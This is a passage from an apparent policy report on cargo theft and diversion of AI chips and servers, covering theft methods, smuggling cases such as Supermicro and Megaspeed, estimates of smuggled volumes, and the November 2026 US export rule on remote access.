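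The totals are rough. CargoNet's first estimates for the three quarters add up to $666 million, so later reports have already added about 8%. The American Transportation Research Institute, quoted by Fortune (2026), estimates that cargo theft costs up to $6.6 billion a year, nine times CargoNet's figure for 2025.

### What was in the trucks

Much of the stolen "AI hardware" contains no AI chips. In April 2026 thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules that were being shipped from Mississippi to Texas, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026). Police have also recovered stolen cooling equipment and eight pallets of switches made for Meta.

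Frankel's *How cargo thieves are stealing millions* values a larger load, of 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules, at $31 million. The racks can't have held many GPUs, because at the $480,000 per server implied by Cassava's plans, two servers in each rack would have cost $38 million without the memory.

The clearest case of chip theft is from December 2024, when thieves took more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the chips were due to arrive within a day at a San Jose site of the server maker Supermicro.

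In a more recent case, about six pallets of Nvidia hardware worth $11.4 million disappeared after leaving Oakland for Fort Worth, Texas, on 29 August 2026. A truck disguised as a food vehicle collected the pallets on schedule, according to Lilly (2026), in *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment*. Investigators lost its trail in San Bernardino County. Police received a theft report only on 13 September, fifteen days after the pickup, and had announced no arrests by early November. The carrier's identity was still unclear, according to Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*. No one has said which products were on board. The value of about $1.9 million a pallet would be consistent with four eight-GPU servers on each, but the pallets could also have held other expensive Nvidia equipment.

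### How thieves get the freight

Many of the most sophisticated thefts begin when thieves trick someone at a trucking company or freight broker into giving up an email password. They then read the bookings to find out which ordinary-looking trailer is carrying servers. Equipment worth several million dollars often travels as conventional dry freight, with no more security than a load of furniture would get (Verisk, 2026).

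Some gangs then change the delivery address. Others pose as the booked carrier and collect the load themselves. This method grew from 18% to roughly 25% of CargoNet's incidents in the third quarter of 2026. Gangs have also bought trucking companies with good reputations and accepted loads in their names, though Verisk recorded fewer such cases in the second quarter. All these methods work because warehouse staff willingly hand the goods to a driver whose papers look right. The theft may go unnoticed until the customer asks where the delivery is.

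Simpler methods also still work. In July 2025, cameras at a Reno warehouse recorded people driving off at night with a trailer containing about $15 million of Apple products and semiconductors (FreightWaves, *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada*). In September 2026, thieves took two trailers from PlusAI, a self-driving truck company in Fremont, California, one with Nvidia's name on it. They broke the trailers open and found about nine tonnes of sand in each, which the company uses as test weight. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, connects the case to wider efforts to steal AI cargo. The logo may have attracted the thieves, although they also took the other trailer.

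The most violent thefts reported involve staged collisions. Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant and former Los Angeles sheriff's detective, told Wired about two trucks carrying technology from Silicon Valley to Southern California, each followed by private guards in an unmarked car. In the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026), one guard car stopped after a driver hit it from behind, and the other after a car pushed it into a spin. The trucks drove on and never arrived. Pachuca and two other industry figures suspect the truck drivers may have been involved.

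Wired could not verify either incident because Pachuca withheld the identifying details. Two months later, NBC reported similar attacks on a $13 million load bound for Georgia and a $10 million load bound for Texas (summarised in Wilkins, 2026, *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*). Pachuca was a source for that report too, so these may be the same two thefts. South African gangs have long rammed armoured cash vans, and they could ram a truck full of servers in the same way. An escort would offer little protection if the truck's driver had been bribed.

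### Who buys the hardware

David Warrick of Overhaul, a company that sells cargo security, told Rogelberg that international syndicates smuggle the goods to places such as China, Russia and Iran. There is demand in China, where the black-market price of one Nvidia workstation chip, the RTX 6000 Pro, more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Rogelberg cites. The trailer from the $31 million theft was found empty in Irwindale, near Los Angeles. The thieves could have exported the load through the nearby port of Long Beach, but Irwindale is also in one of America's largest warehouse districts, and they could have sold memory modules to almost any American computer dealer. None of these reports traces a stolen load to a named foreign buyer.

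Even if every stolen chip went to China, theft would supply only a small part of what reaches the country illegally. Overhaul has counted more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment since it began tracking them. If all of that equipment had been H100 chips at $25,000 each, the low end of their early price, thieves would have taken about 6,000 chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, and does not attribute them to cargo theft. Even this generous figure for theft is about 2% of the low end of Epoch AI's range. Overhaul will have missed some thefts, but it would need to have missed nearly all of them for theft to be a large part of the supply.

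### What a freight tracker can and cannot do

A freight tracker is a small battery-powered device that finds its position from satellite signals, usually GPS, and reports it over a mobile network. Many also record temperature, knocks, or light, which shows that someone has opened the box. By 2015, some were no bigger than a mobile phone, and shippers could attach them to a truck or slip them inside a package (Fortune, 2015). In the same article, Keith Lewis of CargoNet warned that thieves with their own readers can find the most valuable loads by scanning the radio tags that many companies use to track stock.

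In June 2026 a tracker helped police near Chicago find a stolen trailer carrying about $300,000 worth of copper wire. The thieves had replaced its Alabama number plate with a stolen one from Indiana, but the tracker kept transmitting from a truck yard. Kundu, in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*, adds that police found a second trailer there with about $1 million of data-centre equipment. Police learned of it from the yard's owner, who said the same suspects had left it there a week earlier.

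Thieves can defeat a tracker by jamming it, which means drowning out the faint satellite signals with radio noise. The tracker then stops reporting a position, which a watchful shipper will notice. Spoofing is more deceptive because a transmitter imitates the satellites and the tracker calculates a false position. The truck can then appear to be on its proper route while it heads somewhere else. International criminal networks have used spoofing to steal loaded long-haul trucks, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, which has developed a spoofing detector. An American trucking association also called spoofing a prevalent technique in a 2026 report quoted in RF Design's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Targets Trucking*.

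Thieves often need nothing so sophisticated. The false driver in the $31 million theft agreed to let the shipper track his phone, and the signal disappeared about an hour outside El Paso. A tracker fixed to the trailer is no help once the thieves move the pallets to another vehicle. A tracker hidden among the servers works for longer, but only until someone unpacks them or its battery runs out. Methods that locate the chip itself without satellites avoid some of these weaknesses.

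Trackers can also catch owners who plan to break the export rules. In 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China. Reuters could not establish how often this happened. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* explains that investigators need a warrant or the company's consent. Dell said it was unaware of any government trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia denied installing secret tracking devices. Officials can hide the trackers before the goods leave America, so the method suits a host country with few inspectors.

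### A kilogram of copper and a kilogram of server

Copper cost roughly $13 a kilogram on world markets in early 2026. An eight-GPU server weighs about 130 kilograms and, at Cassava's planned spending, costs $480,000:

- $480,000 ÷ 130 kg ≈ $3,700 per kilogram
- $3,700 ÷ $13 ≈ 280 times the price of copper

Cassava's figure may include cabling and other equipment. If we count only the machine's eight H100s, at $25,000 each, it is still worth about $1,500 a kilogram, nearly 120 times the price of copper. Gold is worth far more, at well over $100,000 a kilogram, though Lewis told NBC that taking such freight was "like stealing pure gold bars".

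Thieves receive only part of the price of what they steal. South African cable thieves got about 12% of the price of processed copper in 2023, or a little over $120 for 130 kilograms. A thief who got the same share of the price of a 130-kilogram server would earn nearly $58,000.

Selling the server is much harder. It uses around 10 kilowatts, most of what a typical South African house can draw from the grid, and its fans are extremely loud. Some newer models also need liquid cooling. Servers and their GPUs carry serial numbers, so a manufacturer that has a list of stolen machines can refuse repairs and warranty claims. Few companies can use such a machine, and most of those would want proof of purchase.

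These obstacles deter casual thieves more than organised ones. In 2015 Lewis said that electronics were easily traceable and that food was the biggest target because it has no serial numbers. Food is still the most frequently stolen category, but Verisk now places business computers among the top targets of organised gangs. A banned buyer with its own data centre already has the power and cooling, and cannot expect a warranty on smuggled chips anyway. Smaller buyers could hide the machines as Malaysia's illegal cryptocurrency miners do. Thieves could also remove the GPUs or memory from a server and sell those much smaller parts.

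### Running data centres, and the rest of the world

The American cases happened on the road or at warehouses, but thieves have also robbed data centres. In December 2007, robbers dressed as police officers tied up staff at a Verizon data centre in London and took computer equipment. Ten years later, burglars stole about 600 cryptocurrency-mining computers, worth around $2 million, from data centres in Iceland, one of the safest countries in the world. A security guard had given them inside information. Police asked electricians and internet providers to report unusual requests for power. Courts later convicted the gang, but the computers were never found.

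CargoNet covers only the United States and Canada, and NBC counted thefts only in the United States, so neither would include a similar theft in Johannesburg, Johor or São Paulo. Owners elsewhere may also keep thefts quiet, since a data centre that admits to losing its customers' servers will find it harder to attract new customers. A lack of reported cases in these places is therefore weak evidence that the chips are safe.

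The small number of chips in the African countries could alone explain their clean record. Nvidia sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in its financial year to January 2025. Dividing all of Overhaul's $150 million in losses by that year's sales gives a loss rate of 0.13%, which is almost certainly too high, because Nvidia has sold much more since. At that rate, Cape Town would lose two or three of its 2,000 GPUs. Ten times the rate would mean losing about 26, or roughly three servers. A single theft could account for all of them, so Cassava could easily go years without a loss through luck.

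Malaysia has enough chips for a clean record to mean more. But diversion is less trouble there than ramming a truck.

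## How do AI chips reach banned buyers without a break-in?

Banned buyers mostly get chips by having someone else order them. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called it his first public acknowledgement. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Both statements could be true, because a chip may change hands several times after Nvidia sells it.

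### Where diversion enters the supply chain

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell builds them into servers. A distributor and then a reseller may buy the servers before they reach the company that will run them. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each of these sales creates an opportunity for smuggling. A seller checks its own customers but may know nothing about who they sell to. Much of the supply chain is also outside the United States, where American investigators find it harder to detect or stop diversion.

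Prosecutors and journalists have described diversion at every link after the chip factory:

| Case | Where the diversion allegedly began | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, California and Taiwan | Insiders at a server maker | $2.5 billion of servers sold, of which $510 million reached China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | A reseller | $300 million of servers | Charges filed in October 2026 |
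| Hao Global, near Houston | A shell company posing as the buyer | $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | A shell company posing as the buyer | 400 A100 chips | Charges filed in November 2025 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | A cloud company | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Under US investigation; denies wrongdoing |

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, adds up the amounts in the four American prosecutions and gets $974 million. This total is only a rough guide to the size of the trade because it combines servers that prosecutors say reached China with attempted exports and, in the Janford case, bank transfers.

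### The insiders at Supermicro

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men associated with Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert AI servers. Wally Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board, Steven Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Willy Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". They allegedly began the scheme around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

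Prosecutors say the men sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that could not have stored or used so many. Brokers then sent most of the machines to China, some in unmarked boxes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025, but that other passages of the indictment imply at least half of the total went there.

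If the charges are right, a Supermicro board member and a sales manager directed the orders themselves, whereas a stranger with a newly registered company would have had to persuade Supermicro's staff that such orders made sense. Their alleged role is much closer to that of the South African executives who steered contracts to their friends than to that of the guards who sold cable from a depot.

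The company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025, which would hold almost 17,000 chips at eight per server. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. On 18 December, the night before a US Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly captured Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and swapping them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that Sun allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

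Checking serial numbers against a list, which two people could do in about a day at Cape Town, would not have exposed this trick. The inspectors would have had to switch on the servers and read each GPU's identity electronically, which takes longer and requires the owner's cooperation or the power to compel it.

Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* reported that Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty in April 2026. In October, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, and Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't settle what Liaw knew or did.

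Prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an inquiry led by Supermicro's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. That finding covers only current managers, and Liaw has left the board and the company has cut ties with all three men. Supermicro had broken export rules before, in a case involving Iran (Gerut, 2026).

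### Front companies and false labels

*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes an alleged scheme run through Janford Realtor, a company that, according to the authorities, never took part in a property deal despite its name. Two men in Florida and California allegedly controlled the company and, with a third, found customers in China. The owner of an Alabama electronics distributor licensed to sell Nvidia products allegedly supplied the GPUs. The group allegedly exported 400 older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 newer H200s. EconoTimes still described the account as an allegation in December 2026.

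The evidence in the Houston case is firmer. Hao Global bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and similar goods. Prosecutors allege that Nvidia's markings were replaced at a US warehouse with labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China, based on a plea deal. Other smugglers have declared chips as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Cape Town exporter who called his scrap metal "polymers and ethylene" used the same method.

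Smugglers don't always need false labels. In the Los Angeles case, the shipping papers gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports to those countries didn't require a licence at the time. A customs officer at the port would have found nothing wrong, because the alleged crime was the plan to send the servers on to China.

Large orders attract more scrutiny, but this does not always prevent smuggling. Epoch AI describes a broker, known only as William, who arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled.

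Chips have reached Russia as well as China. Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, sent 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024 for about $300 million, according to trade records that journalists published that October. The servers held Nvidia or AMD chips and appear to have reached India from Malaysia. At eight chips per server, the shipments contained almost 9,000 chips, more than four times as many as Cape Town has. India has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so the sale apparently broke no Indian law, and even an honest, well-equipped customs service would not have stopped it.

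### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

As a cloud company, Megaspeed had an ordinary reason to buy chips in bulk. By late 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that at most the remaining 50,000, worth about $1.7 billion, could have been diverted. Some of those chips may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and no court has ruled on whether any were diverted.

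The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) describes how Megaspeed became such a large customer. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department barred sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, a newly registered Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it obtained a commitment from the Chinese technology group Alibaba and then billions of dollars in financing. Sellers could supply it without a licence because it was formally Singaporean.

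Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Aivres could buy chips without a licence because the export rules did not cover sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States.

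Alibaba's role suggests remote access as well as diversion. A Chinese customer could remotely use chips that Megaspeed kept in Malaysia. Such rentals were generally legal until the United States restricted them in November 2026.

### What the trade records reveal

Researchers can also look for diverted chips in public records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts that went through companies without credentials for such work. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

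Kondi also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, little more than half the price of one new eight-GPU server. Kondi traced Megaspeed's owners as well and found that they may have links to China.

These numbers are small because the method finds only chips named in a document. A search for Nvidia products will miss servers that a smuggler declares as toys. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume. At $30,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips, roughly a thousandth of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025 alone. The records are good evidence that the routes exist, but they don't show how many chips move through them. The same is true of an earlier search of trade data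 by the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025), which found six shipments worth $642,060 through Vietnam and Malaysia.

Comparing two countries' customs totals avoids some of this problem, because the descriptions don't have to be honest at both ends. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Owning or selling restricted chips is not a crime in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia does. South Africa's copper export statistics have a similar gap.

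The $3.2 billion gap would equal the value of between 50,000 and 100,000 chips, depending on whether each cost $60,000, as in Cassava's plans, or $34,000, as in Megaspeed's imports. Some of those servers will have held no AI chips. The two customs services may also treat goods that pass through a third port differently, so part of the gap could have a legitimate explanation.

### How researchers estimate the total

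CNAS made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling, for 2024. Its researchers simulated two routes. In one, shell companies bought small batches from resellers, and in the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, bought in bulk and forwarded part of each order. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a median of 140,000. As a check, they found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a claimed stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. They considered that figure unreliable because dealers can advertise stock they don't have.

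Epoch AI made a later estimate by coming at the problem from both ends. On the diversion side, it listed known cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up for cases that nobody has found. On the resale side, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by what each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then added a share for chips that never pass through a dealer. The results, with 90% ranges in brackets, are:

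| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The two rows diverge in 2025 because smugglers moved to newer, more powerful chips. The yearly medians don't add up to the total, which is normal when ranges are this lopsided. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for the same two years without naming its source, and Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 is consistent with it.

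Most of the uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled comes from not knowing what share investigators and journalists have detected. If they had found 150,000 smuggled chips, the total would be under 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI puts the rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. These comparisons are sensible because catching an offender often exposes years of earlier dealing, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

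Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's diversion list, or almost 90%. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that only half of Supermicro's $2.5 billion in servers, and none of Megaspeed's missing chips, went to China. Resolving either case at trial would improve the estimate more than another dozen small prosecutions.

The combined range is probably too narrow. The diversion model gives 180,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the resale model gives 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, which narrows the range on the assumption that their errors are independent. But the errors are probably related, because five cases appear on both lists and both models rely heavily on what journalists found.

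### What could the missing chips train?

The 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town give a sense of scale. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, a typical rate for a well-run cluster, then in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Outside estimates suggest that training OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶. The Cape Town chips would need about ten months to match GPT-4's total and about twenty years to match Grok 4's. Developers do not publish figures for the leading models of late 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew at that rate after Grok 4, they would now take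 nearly 2 × 10²⁷ operations, about 300 times what the Cape Town chips could do in 90 days.

But 2,000 chips are enough to train a useful model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The final run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, excluding earlier experiments. Cape Town's chips could supply that in about two months. V3 is now far behind the best models, but it was among the strongest freely available ones when it came out.

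Together, the smuggled chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly the size of a current frontier training run, on the extrapolation above. But no single developer is likely to have them all in one network. One Chinese dealer said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 250 H100s would need about two years to match Cape Town's 90-day total. Scattered chips are still useful for running finished models and for the many small experiments that precede a big training run.

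The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were only about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Broadcom shipped three times as much in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But they make up about a third of China's total. They also exceed the 460,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese buyers had legally bought from foreign suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Smuggling on this scale defeats much of the purpose of the export controls, though it will not end the American lead.

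Some buyers need far fewer chips. Prosecutors in the Janford case say China's military wanted such chips for designing and testing weapons. The 56 chips that Kondi found would be too few to train a frontier model, but a defence laboratory could run many simulations on them. Even a few servers from a small African site would be useful to that kind of buyer.

### Orderly hubs and African data centres

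The known diversion routes have mostly run through places with efficient ports, dependable banks and quick company registration, such as Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and the United States, whereas cable theft thrives where police are stretched and lines are unguarded. Singapore has one of the world's best scores for control of corruption, yet in 2025 its authorities charged three men with fraud over servers in transactions worth $390 million. Malaysia set up a ministerial task force the same year, after the US government asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Its trade minister, quoted by Fortune (2025), said the Americans wanted to be sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship".

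People who divert chips to banned buyers benefit from good administration because, unlike thieves, they have to pay for the goods. A broker known as Mike dealt in chips that cost about $180 million at manufacturers' prices and resold for about $230 million. A business like his needs credit, prompt customs clearance and a company that server makers find credible, while a South African cable thief needs little more than a hacksaw and a buyer. Busy ports also help hide diversion, since an order for 2,000 chips is unremarkable in Johor but would double the stock in Cape Town.

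The list of cases does not show that weak states are safer. Smugglers go where the chips are, and American investigators find most of their cases where American companies and banks leave records. Nobody has calculated what share of chips goes missing in each country, so the cases cannot show whether a chip in Lagos would be at more or less risk than one in Kuala Lumpur.

No African data centre appears in Epoch AI's list of cases, in the routes that Kondi identified or in the five US prosecutions that EconoTimes describes. This is only weak evidence that chips aren't being diverted from African data centres, because the continent has so few of them. If Cape Town lost chips to diversion at the worldwide rate of 3%, it would lose about 60 chips, the number in seven or eight servers, which is too few to stand out in any of these sources.

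The risk will grow with the number of chips. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so smugglers now have a reason to try new countries. A large, half-finished data centre with foreign investors and a plausible need for thousands of GPUs would make a good front. If the site near Casablanca reached its full 200,000 chips, a 3% loss would be 6,000 chips, three times as many as Cape Town has now.

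## What do export rules demand, and who can enforce them in the host country?

US export rules for AI chips changed on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect. This kind of rule is legally binding while the public can still comment on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. It restricts shipments to banned buyers through hubs such as Malaysia, and the rental of chips to those buyers in data centres outside China. It changes much less for most African host countries.

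The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Companies will still take their questions to BIS, whose staff must interpret text they did not draft. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where older rules used "Artificial Intelligence", but it covers the same kind of hardware.

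### Licences for five more countries

Sellers now need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Until November, a Malaysian company could buy any number of Nvidia's best chips without one, as long as its ultimate parent was not in China or another restricted country. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the five as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or a White House adviser. The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so a distributor in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to pass servers to a reseller in the same city.

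Companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt from the licence requirement, provided that BIS receives monthly reports on the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there cannot. The exemption makes some sense because US courts can reach an American parent's directors and assets. But American companies have dishonest insiders too, as Sun's guilty plea in the Supermicro case suggests, and the monthly reports are reliable only if the stock counts they are based on are accurate.

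The same rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) but never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences almost everywhere and given most countries, including all seven host countries in this report, a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s up to the end of 2027. The planned site near Casablanca, with room for 200,000 chips, would have needed special authorisation to exceed Morocco's quota. No such limit now exists, but the older controls still cover chips made outside the United States.

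The US has loosened its policy towards China for some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review of applications to sell the H200 to China, which the bureau now considers case by case. A Chinese company might therefore legally import an H200, a chip that a Malaysian company also needs a licence to buy.

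### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

For years American law did not treat remote access as an export. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing power over a network fell outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, and that their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips to train a model on the data. The servers stayed where they were, and the customer did not need an American licence.

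A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, lists these countries as Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social-media users.

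TPP, or total processing performance, has been the main measure of chip power in US rules since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). To calculate it, a manufacturer takes the chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the number of bits in each operation. Most AI chips can work at several levels of precision, and the highest result counts. For an H100, the sum is:

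- 989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 TPP
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers. These figures use Nvidia's published speeds:

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP per chip | Chips to reach 12 million | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
| B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 222 | 28 |

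At the speeds Nvidia advertises for Rubin, the generation after these, the threshold would be only 60 to 86 chips, or about one rack. If BIS doesn't change the performance limit, the rule will become stricter with each generation.

By this measure, the 300 servers in Kuala Lumpur had more than three times the permitted amount if they held H100s. The operator of the planned site at Centurion, with over 400 B300s, could rent up to about half of its capacity to Chinese companies without a licence.

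A customer with 750 H100s, just below the threshold, could repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about five months. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites that share workloads and data as one system, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers and stay within the rule. Spreading one large training run over these sites would be slow and awkward, but running finished models on them would be easy.

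It is also unclear whether a data centre should count its customers' chip use separately or together. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each using 500 H100s, would be under the threshold if they are counted separately and over it if they are counted together. Morrison Foerster advises clients to raise the counting method in their comments to BIS.

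The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold, its owner or operator must apply for a licence, even if that party had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is the first US rule to deal directly with chips that stay in place and serve a banned customer. But compliance depends almost entirely on the data centre checking who its customers are and who owns them, since customs officers do not see a Chinese company open an account through a new subsidiary in, for example, Mauritius.

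### Egypt needs a licence and Morocco does not

Whether an African buyer needs a licence depends on how the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules, group its country. Officials drew up these groups long before AI chips were a concern. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restored the licence requirement for chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:1 covers countries that raise general national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns over missile technology.

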